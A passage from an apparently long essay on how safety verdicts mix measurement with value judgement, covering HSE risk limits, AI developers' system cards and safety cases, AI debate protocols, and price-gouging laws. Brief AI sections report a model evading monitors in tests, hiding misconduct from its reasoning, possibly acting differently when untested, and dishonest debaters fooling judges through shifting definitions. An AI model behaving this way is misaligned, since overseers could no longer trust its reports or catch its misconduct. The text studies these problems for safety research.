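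ISO/IEC also discourages "safe" as a descriptive adjective, because readers tend to take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong. It prefers "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering", and a laboratory can test slip resistance. An AI developer can partly follow this advice by reporting how often a model refuses to help with a weapon, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model.

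### One in a thousand

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has expressed such decisions as numbers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) classes a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups of workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when others impose the risk on them for the benefit of society as a whole. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for everyone. Risks in between are tolerable if those responsible keep them as low as reasonably practicable.

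According to HSE, these limits come out of negotiation and reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders" as well as what is practicable, so nobody could have found them by counting deaths. The idea of publishing them goes back to the inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. HSE recounts that Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report recommended guidelines on tolerable risk and held that public opinion should underlie them. Setting the limit for workers ten times higher than the limit for the public is also a moral judgment. One could defend it by saying that workers are paid for the risk and can refuse it, though a worker with only one local employer can't easily refuse.

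Once the limits exist, they are useful in a debate. If one quarry worker in 800 dies each year, Alice and Bob can agree that the risk is over the limit, even if Bob thinks the limit is too strict.

But a risk can be under the limit without being considered safe. HSE admits that its upper limits rarely make a difference, since even in construction the death rate in 1999–2000 was 1 in 21,438 workers. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which is low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took action against landlords who endangered tenants by skipping simple checks to save money. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing adventure centres, although officials had noted that few people had died in such activities. People cared about who was to blame and who the victims were, which an average risk of death doesn't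 measure.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Lowrance brings in values only after risk has been measured. The psychologist Paul Slovic questioned this with an example from coal mining, in which the risk per ton of coal fell while the risk per worker rose.

For example, suppose a country's 100,000 miners dig 100 million tons of coal a year, and 100 of them die in accidents. New machinery then lets 40,000 miners dig the same amount, and 60 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 1 to 0.6, but deaths per thousand miners have risen from 1 to 1.5. By HSE's limit for workers, the mines have gone from just tolerable to unacceptable, even though fewer miners die. A minister who needs 100 million tons a year could say that mining has become safer, but a man deciding whether to become a miner has good reason to disagree.

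HSE itself uses more than one unit. For a large industrial site, it proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose 1,000 people live around a chemical works that has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an explosion killing 50 of them, and each resident is equally likely to be among the dead. Each person's yearly risk is

1/4,000 × 50/1,000 = 1/80,000,

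which is well inside the limit for the public. The works still fails the test for large accidents. Someone who thinks 50 deaths in one night are no worse than 50 deaths on separate days would see no reason for the second test.

People also have to decide which harms to count. A count of mining accidents leaves out a miner who dies of lung disease at sixty. ISO/IEC counts damage to property and the environment as harm, whereas HSE's numerical limits cover only deaths. HSE also notes that there is no agreement on how to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or how to weigh deaths from especially dreaded causes such as cancer.

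An engineer could reply that she can report every measure, including deaths per ton, deaths per miner and lung disease, and let others choose among them. None of the figures would depend on her politics. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the measurements themselves must be biased. It also suits a debate, because Bob gains by finding a measure that Alice has left out. But somebody still has to choose which measures to report, as with definitions of well-being. If risk fell by one measure and rose by another, the judge can't say whether mining became safer until she decides whose risk matters for her question.

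The same problem arises with AI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended. But if customers gave Astra three times as many tasks as Sol, Astra would receive about one and a half times as many flags in total. A customer choosing between the models would care about the rate per task, but someone whose computers either model might damage would care more about the total.

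OpenAI also decides in advance which harms to track most closely. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the risks it tracks this way should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company deals with persuasion outside the framework, for example by restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns. If a model slowly made people worse at telling true news from false, the harm might be severe, but it wouldn't be instantaneous and people might eventually recover from it.

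### Thresholds and verdicts

Many AI developers have adopted frontier safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by the model-evaluation non-profit METR, describes these policies as protocols for keeping risks "at an acceptable level". They usually rely on capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities that would require the developer to take further precautions. Developers also state their overall judgment of how much risk remains.

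OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't mean a model is unsafe to release. Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. The threshold concerned Astra's capabilities, but the decision to release it depended on what counts as sufficiently minimizing the risk.

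Much of OpenAI's published case for Astra compares it with Sol, and the comparison is mixed. Astra stays within its authorised limits more often and is harder to trick into breaking its rules. But it is less likely to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and it evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests where researchers told it to. Somebody had to weigh less frequent misbehaviour against the greater difficulty of catching it. Even if Astra had been better on every measure, that would show only that it was safer than Sol, and it might still not be safe enough.

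Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's pre-release tests, contain both thresholds and verdicts. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. The company's internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. It judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low".

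The doubling is a number, but applying it takes judgement. Someone has to decide how long a speed-up must last to count as sustained, and how much of it came from AI rather than new staff or more computers. "Low" is vaguer. In an earlier report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In July 2026, it described the alignment risk from another model, Fable 5, as "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5. On 1 September, it changed this to "low" in its system card for Fable 5.1, because incident reports had made it less certain.

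Opus 5.5 also received a "low" three weeks later, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated alignment audit. The two are consistent, since incidents outside the audit can be a reason to trust its scores less. But readers can't tell from the word "low" how much the scores or the incidents counted. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and both could think they agreed with Anthropic.

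"Low" can also contain a value judgement. A 1% chance of rain this afternoon is low, but hardly anyone would call a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse this afternoon low. If "low" means "low for a risk of this kind", a judge can't check whether a risk is low without deciding how much risk of that kind is too much.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* breaks its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Its four subclaims concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes the company used, and its alignment assessment. The report rates such misalignment "unlikely" in two of these subclaims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

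Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much the evidence overlaps. A judge might start with even odds that a model is misaligned, then get four pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the model is well aligned as if it is misaligned. If the four are independent, the odds of alignment rise to 3⁴ = 81 to 1, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 1.2%. If all four could be wrong for the same reason, such as the model behaving well because it recognises tests, they may be worth little more than one piece of evidence, which would leave the chance of misalignment near 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

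Developers can also change their thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, objected to a change in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. A model used to cross it by significantly helping people who wanted to build such weapons, but now it must be able to stand in for scarce human experts, which Mowshowitz calls strictly harder. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company may have good reasons to correct a badly set threshold, but anyone who says a model is below the threshold should specify which version they mean.

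Outside testers can check some of these claims. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic says external testing is consistent with its own conclusion about research. METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any particular threshold or to assess its alignment, so its work gives little support to the verdict of "low".

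### Sufficient for training, sufficient for release

Other industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched one for a model trained through debate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It calls full safety cases an aspiration.

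OpenAI describes safety cases as arguments "about risk", without the words "acceptably safe". The difference would matter if a developer described the size of a risk in detail but never explained why anyone should accept it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. A model could therefore satisfy all of them and still be unsafe to release.

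OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By then OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. Under a rule like that, a developer can hold a model back because the evidence that it is safe isn't strong enough yet, even if the developer has found nothing wrong with it.

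In the November post, OpenAI says that at each stage it evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". An internal advisory group may review the answer, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The Model Penal Code treats "unjustifiable" similarly, providing no measure for the word but settling who applies it. A December news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes OpenAI's further proposal that rival developers adopt common thresholds, and notes that OpenAI leaves the exact threshold open.

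### A tree for the release claim

Alice claims that a new model, M, is safe to release, and Bob denies it. Her tree has four subclaims with two leaves under each, and the combining rule is AND. The figures are made up. A claim is "measured" if a test or record settles it, "stipulated" if somebody chose it and the judge can look it up, and "judged" otherwise. The brackets show whether the judgement is about facts or values.

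| | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| | M is safe to release | Judged (value) |
| 1 | M can't do the work of a scarce weapons expert | Judged (fact) |
| 1a | M scored 62% on a test of expert laboratory skills | Measured |
| 1b | A score below 80% counts as unable to do the expert's work | Stipulated |
| 2 | M's safeguards are sufficient against misuse | Judged (value) |
| 2a | Testers got past the safeguards in 3 of 2,000 attempts | Measured |
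| 2b | The developer allows at most one success in 500 attempts | Stipulated |
| 3 | The risk that M itself will cause a catastrophe is low | Judged (both) |
| 3a | M overstepped its authority in 25 of 50,000 simulated tasks | Measured |
| 3b | M behaves in real use as it does in tests | Judged (fact) |
| 4 | The remaining risk is worth running | Judged (value) |
| 4a | In trials, people using M finished their work a third faster | Measured |
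| 4b | This benefit justifies the remaining risk, including the risk to people who never use M | Judged (value) |

Half of the leaves are measured, but every claim above them depends on judgment, because each measured leaf supports its claim only together with a leaf that nobody has measured. For example, nobody can draw a conclusion about weapons experts from the test score without first judging what score an expert's work requires.

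Bob can accept all four measurements and still dispute the tree by objecting to the 80% cutoff the developer chose in leaf 1b. If the developer had chosen 60%, M would have exceeded it. The judge can confirm that 80% is the company's policy, but not that it is the right figure. Better evidence could help here. The developer could give the same test to experienced virologists and to students and compare their scores.

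Three of the 2,000 attempts against M's safeguards succeeded, a rate of 0.15%, which is below the limit of 0.2%. But a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.44%. M passes if the developer requires only that the observed rate be under the limit, but fails if it requires confidence that the true rate is under it. How much confidence to require depends partly on how bad it would be to release M wrongly.

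More of the same tests wouldn't settle leaf 3b, since Bob's worry is that M acts differently when nobody is testing it. He can also object that Alice has left out a branch. Under her rule, weapons, other misuse and catastrophes caused by M are the only dangers that matter, but M might be very good at persuading lonely people to hand over their savings. If Alice replies that this harm is too small to need a branch, she is making another value judgement, which Bob can ask her to defend.

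Leaf 4b fails the outsider test. Two judges could agree on every other line of the table and answer it differently, because one thinks faster office work can justify a small risk to strangers and the other doesn't. HSE tried to settle questions like this in advance for whole industries, and it set a stricter limit, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, for people who have a risk imposed on them. Alice might want to apply that limit to people who never use M. She would first have to estimate how likely M is to kill one of them in a year, because "low" is too vague to compare with the limit.

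## Words whose definition shifts from one subclaim to the next

Alice says there are five primes between 0 and 10, but there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The rules of the counting game make her split her total, so she says there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the lower half, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the upper half, she lists 5 and 7. The judge sees only the half that Bob picks and finds nothing wrong with the list, so Alice wins with a false total.

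Alice counts 5 twice. The halves add up to the whole only if one of them leaves out 5, but the upper half contains two primes only if it includes 5. She uses whichever meaning of "between" supports her claim about the half she is discussing.

A team at OpenAI ran into the same trick in 2019, when it had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew little physics. An honest debater argued for the right answer and a dishonest one for a wrong answer. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub. When the air escapes, the ice sinks and displaces more water, but the iceberg as a whole, counting the air it held, displaces the same amount as before. The dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one step and the ice with its air in another. To expose this, the honest debater had to explain two steps of the argument at once in about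 250 characters, which didn't work reliably.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which uses the fact that anyone running a debate between AI systems can save a copy of a debater. For the primes, it works like this:

1. Alice says that there are three primes in the lower half and two in the upper half. The system saves a copy of her at that moment.
2. Bob asks the copy, outside the main debate, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.
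3. The copy answers without knowing which half Bob will challenge, so it can't choose a definition to suit the challenge.
4. If the copy says no, Bob challenges the upper half, where 7 is now the only prime. If it says that both halves include 5, he challenges the split, because halves that overlap don't add up to the whole.
5. If Alice later gives a different definition, Bob shows the judge what the copy said.

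Bob can ask several copies of Alice the same question without letting them confer. If Alice has no fixed definition in mind, the copies will probably contradict one another. If a copy avoids the question, for example by calling it badly framed, Bob can quote that reply when Alice tries to rely on the word. In debates between people, a teammate who has seen only the early rounds can take the copy's place.

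In theory this makes debate much more powerful, because the copies commit Alice to the details of an argument far too long for her to write down. Buhl and colleagues note that debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack, could then settle any question in NEXP, a class of yes-or-no questions where the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long.

### Asking which answer is better

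The OpenAI team also changed what it asked the judge, because some statements are hard to call true or false even when everyone knows the facts. "The king of France is bald" is an example, since France has no king. The judge now sees an answer from each debater and says which is better, rather than ruling on whether a claim is true. The judge can answer the same question about a whole round, which lets Bob object that Alice's halves overlap even though each list is correct.

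This could have helped with the festival dance. If Alice answers that the dance was lewd, Bob can answer that it was a sexual display and that there was nothing wrong with it. A judge like Dan, who wasn't sure whether to call anything lewd, could prefer Bob's answer without deciding whether the word applied.

But "better" is a thin term that doesn't specify what the judge should look for. She might prefer an answer because it is more accurate, more useful to the council, or kinder to the dancer. These considerations rarely conflict in physics but often do in a dispute about values, and two judges could pick different winners without disagreeing about either answer's accuracy. The council also still has to decide whether to pay the grant, even if it finds that "lewd" is a poor word for the dance.

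Comparing answers doesn't stop a definition from shifting either. Alice's answer about each half of the primes may look better than Bob's when the judge considers that half alone, so debaters would still need cross-examination.

### A known gap in a safety case

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre and sends back something like a research paper. Its developers train it through debate so that it won't sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development and excludes "questions that involve (some notion of) value judgements". Buhl and colleagues expect human judges to be less systematically biased on the remaining questions.

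Excluding every value judgement would be difficult. In the sketch, the agent's steps are themselves debated, and typical questions are whether a step is "the right next action" and whether the finished paper is "informative". These words evaluate research rather than people's conduct, but two judges could still agree on what a paper contains and disagree about whether it is informative.

The sketch compares a real debate with an imaginary, exhaustive one in which the debaters pursue every argument and counterargument and a human judges every leaf. Buhl and colleagues need to show that the exhaustive debate would mostly reach true answers and that the real one would nearly always match it. A shifting definition could lead even the exhaustive debate to a false answer. If one judge checked Alice's lower half and another checked her upper half, both would approve. Only someone who compared the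 two lists would see that 5 was in both.

Buhl and colleagues list shifting definitions among their sketch's defeaters, possible facts that would undermine its argument. A debater might define a term differently in different subclaims, and judges who see only the leaves might not notice. They say cross-examination avoids the problem but prover-estimator debate, the protocol their sketch uses, does not. They leave this as an open problem and hope the two protocols can be combined.

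### Why Bob's probabilities don't expose the shift

In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward that grows with the size of his error. The error is the gap between his probability for a claim and what his probabilities for its subclaims imply. At the bottom of the tree, a human judge determines the error. This reward scheme protects Bob from flaws that nobody can find, because Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

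It doesn't protect Bob from the two meanings of "between". Suppose he gives "there are five primes between 0 and 10" a probability of 5%. If he then gives both halves nearly 100%, his figures are inconsistent, and Alice earns a reward for pointing this out. If he lowers the upper half to 50%, she argues that this figure is too low. The judge looks at 5 and 7 and agrees, so she still earns a reward. Bob can avoid both losses only by accepting the false total.

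The protocol also assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the claim above them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim above is wrong with probability at most ρε. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, so a 1% chance of error in each can become a 10% chance of error in the conclusion. ρ is only 4 in their example, where the claim is that most studies find a drug effective and two thirds of the studies do.

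Even a stable split can contain a word whose definition shifts. Some of the studies might call the drug effective because it lowers blood pressure, and others because it prevents heart attacks. The judge could confirm that every study is sound and still wrongly conclude that most of them found the drug prevents heart attacks.

Two papers from 2026 leave this gap open. The July version of prover-estimator debate corrects an earlier version's definition of stability. In its last round, Alice must answer without seeing the rest of the debate, so that her answers at the bottom of the tree fit a single consistent proof. This resembles questioning a saved copy, and it could catch a shifting word if every leaf that used the word had to refer to one entry in the proof where Alice had defined it. The protocol doesn't require such an entry. Without one, Alice can give consistent answers to the leaves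 about the lower and upper halves even if "between" means something different in each.

The protocol by Li and colleagues assumes that every subclaim has one correct answer. If Alice's main claim is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of catching her, where d is the number of levels in the tree. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. But this guarantee requires every false claim to have a false subclaim. If a word changes meaning between Alice's subclaims so that the judge finds each one true, Bob will never catch her, however many debates they have.

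Li and colleagues let the combining rule reject a split, in which case the debater who proposed it loses. A rule could reject any split that uses "between" without specifying whether the endpoints count. It is much harder to write a rule that detects when "unfair" has changed meaning.

### "Unfair" in two subclaims

Suppose a fire service makes applicants carry a 70-kilogram dummy down a ladder, and 60% of the men pass but only 20% of the women. Alice says the service is wrong to use this test. Her two subclaims are that the test is unfair and that it is wrong to use an unfair test. If Bob challenges the first, she cites the pass rates. If he challenges the second, she says that nobody should lose a job for no good reason.

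| What "unfair" means | "The test is unfair" | "It is wrong to use an unfair test" |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women pass at different rates | True | Open to dispute |
| The test excludes people for no good reason | Open to dispute | Hard to deny |

Alice's argument needs one row in which both subclaims are true, but she has taken the easier subclaim from each row. Bob could ask a saved copy of her whether the test would still be unfair if firefighters regularly had to carry people that heavy down ladders. If the copy says yes, he can attack the claim that unfair tests are wrong, because an airline's eyesight test may pass fewer applicants over fifty than under thirty, and few people think the airline is wrong to use it. If the copy says no, the pass rates aren't enough to show that the test is unfair, and Alice needs evidence about the job. If the service's records show that crews always carry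 casualties in pairs, her conclusion may be right even though her first argument was bad.

Alice might honestly refuse to choose between the rows. She could say that she is using "unfair" in its ordinary sense, which both describes the test and condemns it. Inseparabilists would agree that this meaning has no separate parts to choose between. If she keeps to this meaning, the two subclaims do support her conclusion. But the pass rates alone no longer show that the test is unfair, so Bob should ask her to defend the step from "women pass less often" to "unfair". That step contains the value judgement, and cross-examination has at least helped him find it.

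A speaker can also openly change what a word describes. In 1938 Charles Stevenson, who like Hare found two kinds of meaning in moral words, wrote about persuasive definitions, which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leave its emotional force largely intact. Speakers use them, knowingly or not, to redirect people's attitudes. Stevenson's example was "culture". Someone might tell people who admire the well read and call them cultured that true culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept this, they will probably start to admire sensitive people more and well-read people less.

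Alice would be offering a persuasive definition if she said at the start that a fair test really means one that men and women pass at the same rate. Every copy of her could repeat this definition at every stage, so cross-examination would never catch her in a contradiction. Bob would do better to replace "unfair" with its definition in both subclaims. The first, "men and women pass at different rates", is still true. But the second, "it is wrong to use a test that men and women pass at different rates", needs a defence, while "it is wrong to use an unfair test" hardly needed one. Alice may be able to defend it, and then the debate will be about whether unequal pass rates are wrong.

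The OpenAI team also dealt with unclear questions by letting debaters ask a person who couldn't see the debate what the original question meant. In a physics puzzle, this person might say whether to ignore air resistance without unfairly favouring either debater. But someone who had to say what "unfair" meant in a question about the fire service would be deciding much of the debate.

### When an honest debater can't define the word

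Demanding consistency could also penalise honest debaters, though this is inferred from how cross-examination works rather than observed. The OpenAI team tried to choose physics questions with one right answer, so its debates would have been a poor test of this inference.

Suppose Alice sincerely thinks that a hospital ward's rota is unfair. Two of her subclaims are that it is unfair to make the newest nurse work every Christmas, and that it is unfair to give a nurse having chemotherapy as many night shifts as everyone else. Bob asks her copies whether "fair" means that everyone gets an equal share. One copy says yes, thinking of Christmas, and another says no, thinking of the ill nurse. A judge who takes any contradiction as proof of a lie will decide for Bob, although neither copy was trying to mislead.

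Alice could say that shifts should match what each nurse can bear. But that doesn't explain why it would be fair for the new nurse to work every Christmas if she had asked to, or if the hospital paid her triple. Alice can add exceptions, as the outsider did with "cruel", and Bob can keep finding cases they don't cover. If fairness is shapeless in the way McDowell's followers think cruelty is, no neutral definition will cover every case. The OpenAI team recognised a milder form of the problem in physics, where a judge can't simply rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters will also say ambiguous things.

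Bob could ask about cases instead of definitions. For example, he could ask, "Would the Christmas shifts be unfair if the new nurse had asked for them?" Alice's copies can probably give the same answer, since people are often better at sorting cases than at defining words. The question would also force a dishonest Alice to commit to an answer.

But Bob can choose borderline cases. Suppose each copy calls a borderline case unfair 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two copies will then disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If Bob asks both copies about five such cases, they will disagree at least once with probability 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93%. If a single contradiction were enough to defeat Alice, she would lose nearly every debate even when she was honest.

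The rules could let a copy answer "borderline", as long as Alice didn't then rely on that case. They could also count a contradiction only if her argument depended on it. The trick with the primes would still fail, because Alice's total depends on whether the upper half includes 5. Her argument about the rota may not depend on whether it is unfair to ask a nurse with a mild cold to work one extra night. But the judge often has to use her own understanding of "unfair" to tell which cases matter to the argument. A judge who thinks fairness is mainly about equal shares and one who thinks it is mainly about need could disagree about which of Alice's contradictions are serious.

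### Stand-ins that are usually right

A debater who can't define a word may replace it with something measurable that usually goes with what the word describes. Buhl and colleagues allow this in safety cases and call it substitution. A single subclaim that is easier to support replaces the original claim, and they require a "side-claim" to explain why the subclaim captures the important parts of the original.

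Suppose Alice says that a care home is safe, kind, fair and honest, and uses a stand-in for each word. Each stand-in matches the word it replaces in 95% of care homes.

| Word | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| Safe | Residents average less than one fall a year |
| Kind | Staff answer a call bell within five minutes |
| Fair | Residents on public funding wait no longer for help than residents who pay |
| Honest | The home publishes all its fees |

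If the errors are independent, all four stand-ins are right in 0.95⁴ of homes, or about 81%. At least one is wrong in nearly one home in five, even though each is right in 95% of homes. If no home had more than one error, all four would be right in 80% of homes, and if the errors always occurred in the same homes, all four would be right in 95%.

These figures apply to a home picked at random, but Alice has no reason to pick at random. Some homes have few falls because the staff strap residents into their chairs. If Alice knows of one, she can choose it as her example of a safe home, and the judge can't use the 95% figure to tell whether she is right.

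Fixing the home in advance doesn't solve this if Alice can still choose the stand-in. Suppose there are twenty stand-ins for "safe", each right in 95% of homes, with independent errors. The chance that at least one is wrong about this home is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the home is unsafe, Alice will use a stand-in that wrongly classifies it as safe.

Using several stand-ins for the same word would help if their errors were independent. A majority vote of five stand-ins for "safe" would then be wrong in only about 0.1% of homes. This is the kind of stable split that Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind. But strapping residents into chairs also stops them from wandering off and hurting one another. If three of the five stand-ins were counts of falls, missing residents and injuries from fights, all three could therefore be wrong for the same reason.

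Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, but worry about systematic ones. Even random errors in stand-ins could become systematic, because training rewards debaters for winning, and a debater who learns where a stand-in fails can keep using it there. Bob's best reply is to tell the judge about the straps and dispute the side-claim that a home with few falls is safe. To rule on his objection, she has to decide for herself whether a home like that is safe.

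## Price gouging laws and four ways to debate a thick claim

A hardware store raises the price of its snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) had interviewers describe this case by telephone to 107 randomly chosen adults in Toronto and Vancouver. Asked to rate the store's action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, 82% chose unfair or very unfair. The margin of error on that figure is about seven percentage points.

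Suppose Alice says that a store was price gouging and Bob says it wasn't. "Price gouging" describes raising prices sharply when buyers have little choice, and it also condemns the seller. California law replaces the term with a numerical limit on price increases, while New York has courts decide whether a price was "unconscionably excessive". Alice and Bob could use either approach. They could also ask whether a particular group of people would call the increase price gouging, or drop the term and debate which pricing policy would be better.

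### Replacing the word with a number

California's Penal Code makes it a crime to raise certain prices by more than 10% in the 30 days after an official declares an emergency, according to the text on FindLaw, current in January 2026. The limit covers food and other consumer goods, emergency supplies and fuel, among other things. Offenders can be jailed for up to a year. A store that raised a price from $15 to $20 would be $3.50 over the limit of $16.50.

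Alice needs four leaves:

1. An official declared an emergency that covered the store's area.
2. The store charged $15 just before the declaration.
3. It charged $20 within 30 days after it.
4. Higher costs do not excuse the increase.

The judge can check the first three against public records and receipts, whatever she thinks of shopkeepers. The fourth takes some arithmetic. Cal OES's *Price Gouging*, a state guide, explains that a seller may exceed the limit by proving that extra costs directly caused the increase, as long as the price is no more than 10% above the seller's cost plus the usual markup. Suppose the store normally pays $10 for a shovel and adds $5. If its supplier now charges $15, cost plus markup is $20 and the ceiling is $22, so the store may charge $20. If the supplier charges $12, the ceiling is $18.70, so $20 is too high. An amendment signed on 30 September 2026, which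 appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026), turns the exception into an affirmative defence. In a debate, Bob would therefore have to raise the exception himself and prove that it applies.

Some details of the law match the survey responses. When a grocer passed on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce, 79% found it acceptable. When a dealer charged $200 over the list price for a scarce car, 71% called it unfair, but only 42% did when he ended a $200 discount instead. California similarly lets a store that was running a sale calculate its limit from the normal price. If the shovels normally cost $18, the limit is $19.80, which the store exceeds by 20 cents.

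But the number also misses cases. If nobody declares an emergency after the snowstorm, this law lets the store charge $50. The law also allows small increases, which people sometimes think are unfair. In the survey, 76% thought it unfair for a grocery chain to charge 5% more in the one community where it had no competition. The answers did not differ significantly when the increase was 10% or 15%, which suggests people objected to the chain using its position at all.

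The numerical limit can also apply to sellers whom few people would condemn. In a survey, 74% of respondents called it unfair for a store to auction a scarce doll just before Christmas, but only 21% did when told that the proceeds would go to UNICEF. California's law has no exception for a store that raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $20 and gives the extra $5 to a homeless shelter.

Sellers who know the exact limit can also plan around it. After fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles in January 2025, the 10% limit applied to rents. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Unlawful business practices* (2026) quotes the legislator who wrote the 2026 amendment as saying that some landlords avoided the limit by offering leases longer than the one year the law then covered, charging by the day or starting major renovations after the fires. Other landlords obeyed the limit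 by leaving homes empty. The amendment addresses the three forms of avoidance, but it can't make landlords rent out empty homes.

The 10% threshold for price gouging is a convention. When New York's attorney general considered the same figure for her draft rules, the stated reason, according to Newsday, was that most governments across the country used it. That is a sensible reason for choosing a rule that businesses in several states can follow. However, as with an AI developer's threshold, the judge can look up the figure but can't check whether it is right.

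### Letting a judge apply the word

New York's statute, also on FindLaw, bans "unconscionably excessive" prices for vital goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market. The court decides whether a price fits that description as a question of law. It may base a violation on an "unconscionably extreme" excess, the seller's use of "unfair leverage", or both. These phrases would give little help to an outsider who couldn't apply "unconscionably excessive".

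In a debate on this model, Alice and Bob would first write a full description of what happened, including the store's prices and costs, the depth of the snow, what other stores charged and who needed to get out that morning. They could split any disputed fact into leaves as usual. The last leaf would be "On these facts, $20 was an unconscionably excessive price", which the judge would answer as a single question.

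The debaters can help the judge by arguing from settled cases. Alice might cite a 1988 ruling by New York's highest court about a Long Island retailer who sold portable generators during the power outage caused by Hurricane Gloria. According to LexPlug's *People v. Two Wheel Corp*, the court held that a price can be unconscionably excessive because the merchant exploited the unequal bargaining power that the disruption created. Bob could answer that shovels are different, because a family can borrow one from a neighbour but can't borrow electricity when the neighbour's power is also off. Alice might reply that the neighbour is using his shovel. The judge still has to decide which of these similarities and differences matter, since the ruling on generators doesn't settle that.

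She can consider the shelter, the missing competitor and anything else that a 10% limit ignores. But another judge might read the same description and disagree, and a store owner who wants to charge $18 tomorrow can't be sure whether the law allows it. The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, calls the statute "inherently subjective".

New York has since added numerical thresholds while keeping the word. Rules finalised in January 2026 presume that any price increase of more than 10% is a "gross disparity", which is one way to establish an initial case against the seller (Ryan, 2026, *Understanding New York's New Price-Gouging Rules*). They also presume that a seller with more than 30% of the market violates the law if it raises the price of an essential product at all during a disruption. A seller can answer by showing that its profit on each sale has not grown, or that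 costs outside its control have risen. The shovel store raised its price by 33%, so it would have to show one of these. A debate could likewise use a number to decide which debater has to speak next, without deciding which one is right.

The table compares the two laws with the survey for a case in which an emergency has been declared and a New York court regards snow shovels as vital. The last three survey figures come from the questions about groceries, lettuce and the doll, so the comparison is rough.

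| What the store does | California | New York | Called it unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the price from $15 to $20 with no change in costs | Unlawful | Presumed unlawful | 82% |
| Has no competitor and raises the price by 5%, to $15.75 | Lawful | Presumed unlawful | 76% |
| Charges $20 because its supplier charges $5 more | Lawful if the store proves it | Lawful if the store proves it | 21% |
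| Charges $20 and gives the extra $5 to charity | Unlawful | Presumed unlawful, though the store could argue that its profit hasn't grown | 21% |

### A dispute over fourteen generators

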